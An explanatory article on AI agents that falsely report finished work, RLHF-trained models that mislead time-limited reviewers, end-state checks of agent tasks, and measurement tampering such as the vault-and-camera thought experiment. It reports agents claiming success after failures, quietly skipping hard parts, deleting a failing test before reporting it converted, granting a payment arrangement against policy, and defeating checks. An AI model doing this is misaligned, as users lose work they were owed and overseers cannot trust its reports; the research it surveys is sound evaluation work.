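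That explains only part of the problem. Advani also tried removing the closing message, and then everything the agent had written, leaving only the customer's requests and the tool results. The best scores were 0.64 and 0.61, respectively. Even without confident language to mislead them, the judges couldn't tell from the tool results whether the final state was right.

A much simpler program, trained on labelled examples to detect words that tend to accompany false success, scored about 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. When it flagged a tenth of the conversations for human review, it caught 72 percent of the false successes, against 13 percent for the best judge. Half its flags were false alarms, and its score dropped to about 0.69 or lower when it was trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. It detects the typical wording of a false success but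 doesn't check the reservation itself.

FaithDetector's results don't contradict this, because the tasks differ. Advani's judges were older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they had to infer the state of a hidden database. FaithDetector used a much stronger model and had to decide whether the records supported each claim. A transcript can support every claim in a report about a reservation that no longer exists. FaithDetector's results are therefore good evidence that a model can catch overclaims, but weak evidence that it can catch false successes. The reliable way to catch false successes is to query the database, which is end-state checking.

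Advani found the same pattern in AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps. Agents there record success or failure in a database field, so the labels do not depend on wording. The agent had recorded success in 75.8 percent of the 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, which shows that false success is not an artifact of the phrase search. The figure is weak evidence of how often current agents falsely report success, because it leaves out 3,120 runs in which the agent recorded no status, and the models tested (GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder) are much older than those in the customer-service runs.

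### Error, habit or deception

An agent may make a false report because it is mistaken, because training has taught it to announce success, or because it means to mislead.

Honest error is most plausible where the agent can't see the result clearly, as when a block sits slightly off its mark but can look fine on camera. In *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), agents operated a simulated two-armed robot using camera images and feedback from the robot, and a hidden program judged the outcome. Across two set-ups, Claude Opus 5 claimed success in 24 of its 79 failed attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in 3 of its 20.

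But most of the mistakes are false claims of success. In the same experiment, Claude Opus 5 wrongly reported failure in only 1 of 71 successful attempts. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, found nine final reports that contradicted the record, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure contradicted the record. If the agents were simply confused, they should wrongly report failure more often, although a finished task may also be easier to recognize than a near miss. Misperception can't explain why an agent would open one proof and report reading 240.

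Smyth and colleagues favour the explanation that agents learn this habit in training. On an easy task, the agent does the work and reports it. Longer and duller tasks take more effort to do, but reporting them stays easy. If the grader sees only the report, training rewards it whether or not the agent did the work, as in the earlier example of the 64 booking attempts. Or perhaps the training tasks were all so easy that the agent always did what it reported. Training then never taught it whether the work or the report mattered, and the difference appears only on a longer task, such as one with 519 files. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt suggests a related idea, that agents pursue apparent success, which covers more than false reports.

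There is some evidence that training can teach models to overclaim. OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. It responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6 percent of their incomplete OverclaimBench reviews. Perhaps the training on impossible tasks didn't carry over to tasks that are possible but tedious, or the graders were only part of the cause. Smyth and colleagues did not test whether training pressure produces overclaiming. Testing this would require training copies of one model with graders that see different evidence, then comparing the copies' reports.

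An agent's false report can be deceptive only if the agent had the truth available. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception in agents, counts an answer as deceptive only if the agent had received a fact that conflicts with it, the conflict could mislead the recipient, and ordinary error and tool failure are ruled out. Some real cases come close to meeting these conditions. In a session that Zhang describes, an agent noted in its visible reasoning that it had removed a failing test, then told the user that the integration tests had been converted, with a tick beside the line.

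Even visible reasoning doesn't always show what an agent believed. In an experiment in *Trilemma* (2026), agents argued for giving someone a particular job. Of the 41 that made false claims, 20 first acknowledged in their reasoning that the claim was false, but 12 of those 20 then reasoned their way into treating it as true. Unlike an agent reviewing files, these agents had a position to defend. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that training can make a model produce a false sentence that has little to do with its beliefs, much as a stick insect's appearance deceives birds without the insect intending it.

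The transcript studies can therefore show that a report conflicts with information the agent had. This rules out some honest errors, such as misreading a camera image, but not others, such as losing track of which files a sub-agent covered. It also can't distinguish a habit of announcing completion from an intention to mislead, because the report and the transcript would look the same in both cases. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe a similar limit in *Done, But Not Sure*, which tests simulated household robots and scores the state of the house separately from the robot's final report. They say a mismatch between the two does not identify an internal cause.

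Telling the robots whether each action had worked helped them complete more tasks, but it made only some models' reports more accurate. Better information corrects an agent that was mistaken, but an agent that reports completion regardless of what it knows needs a grader that checks the claim.

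## Work that passes review and does not serve its purpose

An agent can report its work truthfully and still hand over something useless. Suppose a company asks an agent for a memo on travel costs. The agent correctly says it compared fares on twelve routes, but the fares are last year's and the advice based on them is wrong. Checking the transcript would only confirm that the agent made the comparison, so someone has to judge the memo itself.

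People who know a subject are often good at judging work in it. But when a developer uses their approval to train an agent, the training changes the work they judge.

### How training on approval changes the work

Suppose the company's finance staff grade the agent's memos during training and spend five minutes on each. They check the arithmetic, look for a clear recommendation and confirm that every figure has a source. They don't open the sources, so a memo with last year's fares gets the same grade as one with current fares. But current fares take more searching, and sometimes the agent finds none, leaves a gap in a table and loses marks. Memos with old fares therefore score slightly better on average, and training makes them more common. This can happen without anyone asking for it and without the agent intending to mislead anyone.

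The same process also improves the memos. Staff mark down wrong sums, so wrong sums become rarer. The overall result depends on whether training mostly repairs the faults that staff notice or mostly hides them.

Suppose 70 of every 100 memos are good enough to act on. If the reviewer approves 95 percent of the good memos and 30 percent of the bad ones, the approved pile contains on average 66.5 good memos and 9 bad ones, so about 88 percent of it is good. If training then makes the bad memos look better, so that the reviewer approves 90 percent of them, the pile contains 66.5 good memos and 27 bad ones. Only about 71 percent of it is now good, compared with 70 percent if the company accepted every memo unread.

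Training could also have gone better. Suppose the nine bad memos that first got through had faults the reviewer never looks for, and the other 21 had faults the reviewer can see. If training fixes all 21, there are 91 good memos, and the reviewer still approves the nine bad ones.

| | Good memos per 100 | Bad memos approved | All memos approved | Good share of approved memos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
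| Before training | 70 | 30% | 75.5% | 88% |
| Training hides faults | 70 | 90% | 93.5% | 71% |
| Training repairs visible faults | 91 | 100% | 95.5% | 91% |

In both cases the reviewer can no longer separate good memos from bad ones. When training repairs the visible faults, every memo the reviewer still rejects is good. The company is better off than before in that case and worse off in the other, but the approval rate rises to about 95 percent in both, so the company can't tell from the rate which has happened.

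The effect of a review is easiest to see in terms of odds:

odds that an approved memo is good = odds before review × (share of good memos approved ÷ share of bad memos approved)

The odds before review are 70 to 30, or about 2.3 to 1. Before training, the ratio in brackets is 95 ÷ 30, or about 3.2, which raises the odds to 7.4 to 1. Once training has hidden the faults, the ratio is 95 ÷ 90, or about 1.06, so approval is almost no evidence that a memo is good.

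### Reviewers with three minutes

To find out which of these things training does, researchers need a measure of correctness that doesn't depend on the reviewers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two tasks that have such a measure. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), a common training method, people rate a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the first model to get high predicted ratings.

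In the question-answering task, a small model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two AI models. The other had learned from people who judged such answers and arguments without a time limit.

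In the programming task, another small model wrote solutions to difficult problems, each with about 34 tests. The researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they watched how their reviewers worked. The reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. For the questions, 35 people hired online, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes for each judgment and could consult the passage. For the programs, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. The table compares their judgments of the outputs from before and after training.

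| | Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | Questions, untimed judgments | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Reviewers' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | +18.3 points |

The models' correctness barely changed, so training seems to have hidden faults much more than it fixed them. With the reward model based on untimed judgments, reviewers were wrong 58.5 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. The researchers measured approval of wrong outputs only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the reviewers had not simply met harder questions.

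After training, the question-answering model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, or with consistent but untrue arguments. The programming model made fewer of the common errors that people look for, wrote code that was harder to read, and produced partly wrong programs that passed the reviewers' own tests.

The experiment has some limits. A 5,000-token passage takes about a quarter of an hour to read, so the reviewers could only skim it. In the programming task, the researchers had designed the reward to imitate their reviewers' habits, which makes the trained model's success in fooling those reviewers less surprising. The question-answering results are stronger evidence because nobody had fitted those reward models to these reviewers. Both trained models were also small by current standards, with about seven billion parameters. A stronger model can answer more questions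 correctly, which gives training more opportunity to improve the work itself.

Training one reward model on the judgments of people with unlimited time also didn't help much. Approval of wrong answers rose by about 24 points with either reward model. A reward model only approximates the judgments it learned from, and training can exploit its mistakes.

Wen and colleagues also tried to catch the misleading outputs with a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity. The same method had almost perfectly detected a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger. Here it did no better than chance, possibly because nobody had trained these models to mislead and there was no single trigger to detect.

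### Whether newer models mostly look better

Ryan Greenblatt makes a similar claim about much stronger models in the April 2026 essay for Redwood Research. Greenblatt thinks AIs are improving faster at making their work seem useful than at making it useful, especially where the work is hard to check. Users often feel that a project is going well and later find out that the AI accomplished much less than it seemed.

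The evidence comes mainly from Greenblatt's own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In one small project, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a paper on the "reversal curse", the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often can't infer "B is A". The model often skipped substantial parts of the project without saying so. It was most likely to skip the trickier parts, where a reader couldn't easily tell whether it had finished. Its write-ups contained long lists of completed work, sometimes with ticks. A limitations section might mention a missing part without making clear that the model had simply skipped it.

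When Greenblatt asked the model directly whether it had completed all its instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't. So an overseer can learn a lot from one quick question, at least with these models. The answer also suggests that the model could have recognized that the work was incomplete before handing it over.

Greenblatt found AI reviewers useful in simple cases, but less so where an agent had cheated, because those runs achieved less and looked better.

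All this comes from one expert's experience and other people's impressions. Greenblatt gives agents unusually hard tasks, often leaves them unsupervised for a long time, and expects that people who work closely with an AI on ordinary software see far fewer of these problems. Greenblatt is therefore well placed to notice the behaviour but can't establish how common it is. The claim about which ability is improving faster is also an impression rather than a measurement.

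Greenblatt gave about a 70 percent chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, and about 45 percent that it would be almost gone. Both forecasts are for harder tasks, ones as difficult for the models of April 2027 as Greenblatt's tasks were for the models of April 2026. Greenblatt still thought it very likely that similar behaviour would persist where experts often disagree and checking the work is nearly as hard as doing it. Companies have a strong incentive to fix the problems that customers notice and a weaker one to fix the rest, which is the same kind of selection as in the memo example.

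Greenblatt attributes most of the behaviour to a jumble of "subconscious" habits left by training, rather than to deliberate sabotage. One reader replied that this was too mild, since an AI trying to get whatever training rewarded would behave the same way. Another was more worried about ability. Even if developers cured the overselling, an AI might be unable to solve the hardest problems and produce answers that look right both to people and to itself. Such answers would be harder to notice than a skipped task.

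Greenblatt accepts that some of the examples could be failures of ability. A reviewer deciding about one memo gains little from knowing the cause. A developer needs to know it, because better grading can help an agent that can do the work but doesn't, and won't be enough for an agent that can't.

### What careful readers find

Testing Greenblatt's claim about speed would require measuring both how good the same work seems and how good it is, over several generations of models. The closest study to this found that maintainers would decline about half of the AI patches that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a figure Kirgis and colleagues cite. The study also contains some of the best evidence for inspection.

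Four active maintainers of three open-source projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches by agents built on five models from 2024 and 2025. The benchmark's automated tests had passed 265 of these patches and failed 31. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already accepted. They worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

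The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human patches, so some of their rejections reflect taste or changed standards. The researchers therefore treated 68 percent as a score of 100, so an agent with a 34 percent acceptance rate would score 50. On that scale, the agents' scores from maintainers were still about 24 points below their scores from the automated tests.

Many of the rejections were about code quality, such as patches that were too long or ignored the project's conventions. In other cases the patch broke something else or didn't fix the reported problem, even though it had passed every test. The maintainers had no testing tools in this set-up, so they found these faults mainly by reading the code. The tests rarely rejected a valid fix. When the maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 problems, they found that this had happened for only one.

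The four maintainers knew what else in the project depended on the changed code, and the tests covered only some of those dependencies. Developers train coding agents heavily to pass tests, but probably nobody had trained these agents on these maintainers' judgment. The remaining faults in the patches were therefore ones that tests tend to miss, and the maintainers could see many of them.

The study gives only weak support to Greenblatt's claim. The gap between the test results and the maintainers' judgments grew by about 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5, so there is a fair chance that it wasn't growing at all. Among models that were the best available at their release, the estimated growth was only 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, which the tests don't measure.

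The maintainers' verdicts aren't a perfect measure of usefulness either. Nobody released the rejected patches to see what would go wrong. The agents also had only one attempt each, while a human developer normally revises a patch after comments, and many of the faults looked easy to fix.

All five models are now old, but the research group Epoch AI has tested much newer ones on work its own staff do. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a round from October 2026 in which six models attempted 11 tasks. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers and experiment design. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

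*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch scored AI models' work against the standards it applies to employees. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every output if an employee had submitted it. The models may have met mostly the easier requirements. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

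GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then wrongly presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader without experience of such experiments might well have believed it, since the failures were real.

Epoch had dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Staff now partly automate that step. The 65 percent figure covers only the remaining tasks, so it somewhat understates how much of Epoch's work AI can do.

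In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the two newer ones named in its title. None met the standard for employees, although those two had the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. So on these tasks, people who do the work themselves could still find faults in the output of the strongest public models.

### When a review is informative

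The reviewers with three minutes did badly and the maintainers did well, but the maintainers were also experts, knew the projects and had probably played no part in training the agents. Comparing the two groups therefore can't establish which difference mattered most.

Wen and colleagues isolate the effect of training. Reviewers from the same pool had the same time and materials before and after training, so their lower accuracy afterward must come from the change in the model's outputs. The time limit probably matters too. Groups of three to five people determined the benchmark's correct answers by reading the same passages without a time limit, so the passages contained what a reviewer needed.

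A reviewer often needs both expertise and access to the setting, though the two are hard to separate. To catch GPT-6 Astra's mistake, a reviewer has to know that a low token limit can produce missing answers and has to see what the limit was. An expert who receives only a polished summary may have no way to check the limit. A finance director who knows fares well can't tell that the memo's figures are old without opening its sources.

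A reviewer who had no part in an agent's training can still miss its mistakes. In the RLHF experiment, the researchers didn't train the question-answering model on judgments from the 35 people who reviewed its answers, but training still made wrong answers harder for them to spot. These reviewers presumably shared many habits with the people whose judgments shaped the reward. A new reviewer helps more by checking something the reward left out, as the maintainers did. If the developer then trains on the new reviewer's verdicts, that advantage will probably shrink.

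A company can measure how informative its reviewers' approval is by giving them memos whose quality it already knows. If the finance staff approve 19 of 20 good memos and 18 of 20 bad ones, their approval is almost no evidence that a memo is good, however carefully they read. The company should repeat the test after the agent's next round of training, because the faults may have changed. To sort the memos into good and bad, somebody first has to find out what the airlines actually charged.

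## Checking the end state instead of the report

For many tasks, a program can check what an agent did by reading the records the agent had to change. In August 2026 Microsoft released ThinkingBox, a system for testing agents this way. In its main example, a hotel guest asks a support agent for a quiet room. The agent looks up the booking and replies that it has added the request, but the booking's list of special requests is still empty, as the guest discovers at check-in.

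### A request for a quiet room

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* explains how the system catches this. Before any run, the test's author writes two versions of the records. In the starting version, the booking has no special requests and the guest's support ticket is open. In the required version, the booking lists a quiet room away from elevators and ice machines, and the ticket's status is "solved". A run then has six steps.

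1. ThinkingBox starts a private copy of the booking and support systems and loads the starting records. Every run gets a new copy, so nothing left over from one run can affect another.
2. The agent receives the guest's first message, which leaves out the booking reference. A second model plays the guest and gives the reference and the exact preference only if the agent asks.
3. The agent reads and changes records with the tools the task allows. It has no other way to change them.
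4. When the conversation ends, ThinkingBox collects the final records with a command that the agent never sees. This separation also makes it harder for an agent to tamper with the check.
5. A program compares the final records with the required ones. It reduces each database to a short code, called a hash, which in practice matches only if the contents are identical.
6. ThinkingBox shuts the copy down.

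The comparison doesn't use the agent's closing message. But the agent also has to tell the guest that a quiet room is subject to availability, and the database doesn't record whether it did. A model therefore reads the message and answers yes or no only to whether the agent told the guest this.

A developer could instead require a fixed sequence of tool calls, such as fetching the booking, fetching the customer's profile, changing the booking and updating the ticket. Microsoft calls this brittle. An agent may read the ticket first, skip the profile or repeat a failed lookup, and still leave the records correct. A test that compares only the calls' names would also pass an agent that changed the wrong guest's booking.

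Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced this way of grading customer-service agents in *τ-bench*, a set of 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. In one task, a shopper wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If only the return or the exchange is possible, the shopper wants whichever saves more money. The agent passes if the return is the only change to the database and the agent's messages contain both possible savings, $54.04 and $41.64. The database and the messages each get a score of 0 or 1, and the task score is the product of the two.

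Comparing the final database with the expected one works only if each task has a single correct outcome. Yao and colleagues ran every retail task more than 40 times and checked the ones that agents rarely or never passed for ambiguous instructions. They caution that even a matching database may not be enough, because an agent could process a return without getting the confirmation from the shopper that the store's policy requires.

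### Twenty attempts at each task

Microsoft's test set has 507 tasks in online retail, hotel booking, car insurance, a bank's internal IT support, and IT and HR support at a consulting firm. Microsoft first ran each of 12 models 20 times on every task. The best model, GPT-5.4, passed 65.36 percent of its runs. It passed all 20 runs on 128 tasks, about a quarter of them, and failed all 20 on 45 tasks.

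Two measures capture this difference. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. The second, pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced, is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent passes c of its n runs at a task, the estimates for that task are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, and the benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. Suppose an agent passes a task in 10 of 20 runs. Those 20 runs form 190 pairs. Both runs passed in 45 of the pairs, so pass^2 is about 24 percent. Both failed in another 45, so pass@2 is about 76 percent. With 20 runs, pass^20 is the share of tasks that the agent passed every time, and pass@20 is the share it passed at least once. For GPT-5.4 these are 25.25 and 91.12 percent.

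Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, report results for newer models, though not for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Model | Runs passed | Tasks passed every time | Tasks passed sometimes | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

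GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 passed a similar share of their runs, but a company would have to use them differently. It could give Astra the kinds of requests it always handles correctly and have staff handle the kinds it always gets wrong. Kimi-K3 is unpredictable on most tasks, so someone would have to check nearly every result. Retrying a failed task helps only if the first attempt did no lasting harm.

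Even passing 20 runs out of 20 is limited evidence that an agent is reliable. An agent that fails 5 percent of the time has about a 36 percent chance of passing 20 runs in a row (0.95^20).

Agents are much more consistent on some other tasks. The system in *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) attempted each of the 116 phone tasks in AndroidWorld, an older benchmark, three times. It passed every task at least once and passed 94 percent of the tasks on all three attempts.

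In Microsoft's original ThinkingBox results, averaged across the 12 models, 77.5 percent of failed runs contained a tool error, a failed precondition or an unsuccessful lookup from which the agent didn't recover. The agent made a wrong change in 12.1 percent, gave an incomplete or contradictory reply in 7.9 percent, and never attempted the required change in 2.5 percent. The shares in the later results are similar. A program assigns each failed run to one category, checking for unrecovered tool problems first, so that category also includes runs with other faults.

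In one such run, a newly promoted bank employee asked for write access to an internal program. The agent tried to grant it and got an error, because the employee already had read-only access. The agent needed to remove the old access first, but instead it told the employee that it had made the update, which is a false success.

In another run, the agent's report was true but the end state was wrong. An insurance customer asked for more time to pay $210. Her records showed two payment arrangements in the past year, the most the company's rules allowed her, so the agent should have refused. It read the records, granted a third arrangement anyway, and correctly told her that the account now showed three. Every tool call worked, and an overseer who compared the report with the transcript would have found no false statement.

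Li and colleagues also tested how many failures a simpler grader would have missed. They examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models. In 81 percent of the runs, the agent ended the conversation normally after making at least one call that changes records. In 67 percent, the last tool reply also contained no explicit error, so a grader that accepted all these signs as proof of completion would have passed those runs.

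Tests of short programs don't reveal these differences between models either. The older model o3-pro scored about 3 points below GPT-5.4 on HumanEval+, a set of small coding exercises, but 46 points below it on ThinkingBox. This is partly because both models score close to the maximum on HumanEval+, but its exercises also don't require an agent to question a customer, follow a policy or recover from a failed call.

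Li and colleagues also used the end-state check as a training reward for Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open-weight model. After training on 187 separate tasks, its pass rate on the test set rose from 51.7 to 60.8 percent. However, the test uses the same kind of check, so it can't reveal what the check misses.

### Where end-state checks go wrong

Some checks rely on weak evidence of the effect. For example, a test might pass any agent that clicks "Save" on a booking page, even if the agent edited the wrong booking or the website rejected the change. Anthropic describes a better check in WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks. The check confirms that an order exists in the shop's database instead of relying on the confirmation page.

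Gao and Zhou (2026), in *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?*, audited the saved records of five benchmarks. They wrote a checklist of what success required in each case, then sorted the runs by whether the records supported success, contradicted it or left it undecided. Counting every undecided run as a failure gives the lowest score the records allow, and counting every one as a success gives the highest.

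| Benchmark | Reported score | Range the records allow | Undecided runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 61.0% | 15.9–65.9% | 50.0% |
| AgentDojo (tasks with attacks on the agent) | 80.7% | 63.7–80.3% | 16.7% |
| tau3-retail (online shop) | 77.0% | 70.7–71.0% | 0.3% |
| AppWorld (everyday apps) | 73.3% | 73.3% | 0.0% |
| MiniWoB (small web tasks) | 40.0% | 39.3% | 0.0% |

AndroidWorld's range is wide because the saved files often lacked the phone's final state, so nobody can confirm those verdicts afterwards. This doesn't mean that half the verdicts were wrong. The result for tau3-retail is narrower but more worrying, because the reported score is higher than the records allow. Its grader could accept runs in which a required action had failed. AppWorld's score was fully confirmed, so the problem is not inherent in end-state checking.

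A check can even pass an agent that does nothing. If a customer asks for something the airline's policy forbids, the correct final database may be identical to the starting one. According to Daniel Kang's *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, τ-bench counts an agent that takes no action as correct on 38 percent of the airline tasks. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), which Kang co-wrote, reviewed ten agent benchmarks and found faults in how seven of them judged outcomes. ThinkingBox's developers inspected each task to make sure doing nothing would fail. One way to do this is to require a ticket that records the refusal.

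Other checks find the right change but miss damage elsewhere. Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World of Workflows*, studied this in a version of ServiceNow, software that companies use to manage equipment and support requests, with 55 workflows that automatically change records when certain conditions arise. In one example, an agent assigns equipment to an employee, who then has more than three items, and the agent sees only that its assignments succeeded. A workflow then lowers the employee's security clearance, which triggers another workflow that takes away any equipment the employee is no longer cleared to have.

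Gupta and colleagues gave agents 50 long tasks with rules to obey, then checked the final database for whether the agent had reached the goal and whether it had broken a rule. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the goal in 32 percent of the tasks, but in only 4 percent without breaking a rule. A grader that checked only the goal would have credited it with 14 tasks in which it had broken a rule. The figures for GPT-5.1 were 22 and 2 percent. These models are about a year old and the sample is small, so the percentages are weak evidence of how current agents perform, but they show how much a score can depend on whether the grader looks for side effects.

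Part of the problem was that the agents couldn't see what the workflows did. When the researchers gave them a log of every database change, Sonnet 4.5 reached the goal in 58 percent of the tasks, and in 30 percent of the tasks it also obeyed the rules. An overseer could use the same log, but Gupta and colleagues note that such logs are often slow and expensive to collect and may require special access.

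ThinkingBox catches side effects within its own systems because it compares whole databases. Li and colleagues found an unwanted extra change in 43 percent of the failed runs they examined. But any difference counts as a failure, even one that is harmless or improves the result. To limit these false failures, the developers excluded tasks with several defensible outcomes, so the scores don't cover requests that competent employees might reasonably handle differently.

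Claude Opus 4.5's loophole booking in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, shows what can happen when such a case remains. Anthropic judged the result from the customer's side, but the airline wrote the policy and might have wanted an agent to follow its purpose and not use the loophole. Whether the test was wrong therefore depends on whose interests the agent was meant to serve. Someone has to read the transcript to decide that, because comparing databases can't settle it.

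*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes eight less debatable cases from OSWorld, a test in which agents operate a desktop computer. In these cases, the agents found valid solutions that the checks didn't recognize. The study also used AI judges to look for grading errors, and they found only about half as many wrongly rejected solutions without screenshots as with them. Such errors are therefore harder to find when a benchmark publishes only its verdicts.

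Repeated failure can help locate a faulty check. Anthropic advises that when a strong model fails a task in every one of many runs, the task is usually broken. Of the 507 tasks in ThinkingBox, Claude Opus 5 never passed 106 and Kimi-K3 never passed 31, so at least 75 of the tasks that Opus 5 never passed are possible to pass. Opus 5 may make the same mistake every time, or it may consistently use a valid approach that doesn't match the required records. Its transcripts on those tasks would be a good place to look for valid solutions that the checks reject.

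A narrower check would accept more solutions but miss more side effects. A good compromise is to specify which records must change, which may vary and which must stay the same. AppWorld's tests work roughly like this, since they accept alternative solutions and still check for unwanted changes. Writing such a test takes more thought than saving one correct database.

An end-state check also usually doesn't cover what the agent tells people. On 477 of ThinkingBox's 507 tasks, the final message has no effect on the verdict. An agent that cancels the right booking but tells the guest it is still valid could pass.

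### A database row and a quiet room

ThinkingBox has no actual hotel, so checking the row in the booking table checks the agent's whole effect. In a real hotel, the row records what the guest wants. A receptionist may overlook it, every quiet room may be full, or the room may be above a bar. The agent has to warn the guest about availability because a correct row doesn't guarantee a quiet room.

Whoever writes a simulated task knows the starting records, the policy and everything the customer wants, so they can also write the required final records in advance. Real requests don't come with that answer, and an overseer who worked out what every record should contain would have done much of the agent's work. A company checking live bookings would more likely ask general questions, such as whether the booking includes what the customer asked for and whether the agent changed anyone else's booking.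 These checks are quick but less thorough than comparing the whole database with a known answer.

In the simulation, only the agent changes the business records, so it caused any difference between the starting and final versions. In a live system, employees, customers and automatic workflows may change the same records while the agent works. The overseer then needs a log of who changed what, and even the log may not identify a workflow the agent set off by accident.

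The simulated customers are easier to deal with than many real ones because they are designed to cooperate, keep the same goal and remember their details correctly. They sometimes depart from their instructions, however. AI judges flagged 6 percent of 19,390 customer replies for unsupported or contradictory claims, although human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags they checked. The tasks are rewritten versions of confidential business cases, and Li and colleagues don't claim that they represent business work in general. A 66 percent pass rate on these tasks therefore doesn't predict the pass rate at a particular hotel company.

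That company can still query its own booking system after each conversation, catch the empty field in Microsoft's example, and correct the booking before the guest arrives. Whether the guest gets a quiet room depends on what the hotel does with the request.

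## When agents cheat the check itself

Suppose the hotel puts a noise meter in each room to check whether its guests get quiet rooms. The manager reads the measurements from a file, and a support agent with access to that file could lower a number without moving the guest to a quieter room. Measurement tampering means changing what a check records without producing the effect it is meant to detect, as the agent would be doing here.

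The objection to effect checks has two premises and a conclusion.

1. An overseer never observes an effect directly, only a record made by an instrument, such as a meter, a camera or a database query.
2. A capable agent may be able to change the record or the instrument.
3. Therefore, a good reading does not prove a good effect.

Premise 1 is true of every measurement, and it does little harm by itself. Even a manager who sits in the room and listens relies on an instrument, their own hearing. Instruments make accidental errors, as end-state graders do, but the hotel can find a meter's errors by testing it against a known sound. Premise 2 adds an agent that may benefit from errors in one direction and may be able to cause them.

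The conclusion is weaker than it looks, because few overseers need proof. Most need to know how much a good reading raises the odds of a good effect. Suppose the meters show "quiet" in 95 percent of quiet rooms and 5 percent of noisy ones. A quiet reading then multiplies the odds that the room is quiet by 19 (95 ÷ 5). If the agent tampers with the readings from half the noisy rooms so that they show "quiet", about 52 percent of noisy rooms will show "quiet", and a quiet reading will multiply the odds by only 1.8. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how often agents can tamper with readings and how often they do.

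### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, illustrates this problem with a thought experiment. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. It has learned to predict what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, and it picks a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. This works when the sequences are simple. But some are too complicated for anyone to follow, and in a few of those the diamond disappears while the camera still shows it, perhaps because a thief has put a picture in front of the lens. People rate that video as highly as one of a safe diamond.

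The system probably has to take the picture into account to predict the video, so it has the information that the diamond is gone. To get at that information directly, the researchers considered training an extra component, the reporter, to read the system's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The training examples would be cases where people know the answer.

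Two different reporters would do equally well on those examples. An honest reporter answers from what the system has worked out about the diamond, while one that imitates people gives the answer someone watching the video would believe. They disagree only when the video misleads people, and in those cases people can't supply the correct training answer. The report considered a series of ways to favour the honest reporter and found a possible counterexample to each.

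In 2023, Redwood Research built the first systematic test of part of this problem. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, by Fabien Roger, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, introduced four datasets of text examples, one of them modelled on the vault. Each example came with several measurements of whether some outcome had occurred. When every measurement looked good, a detector had to decide whether the outcome was real or the result of tampering. To do this, it was given a language model that could predict the measurements. The team's detectors beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible performance. The language model processed examples of tampering but did no tampering itself.

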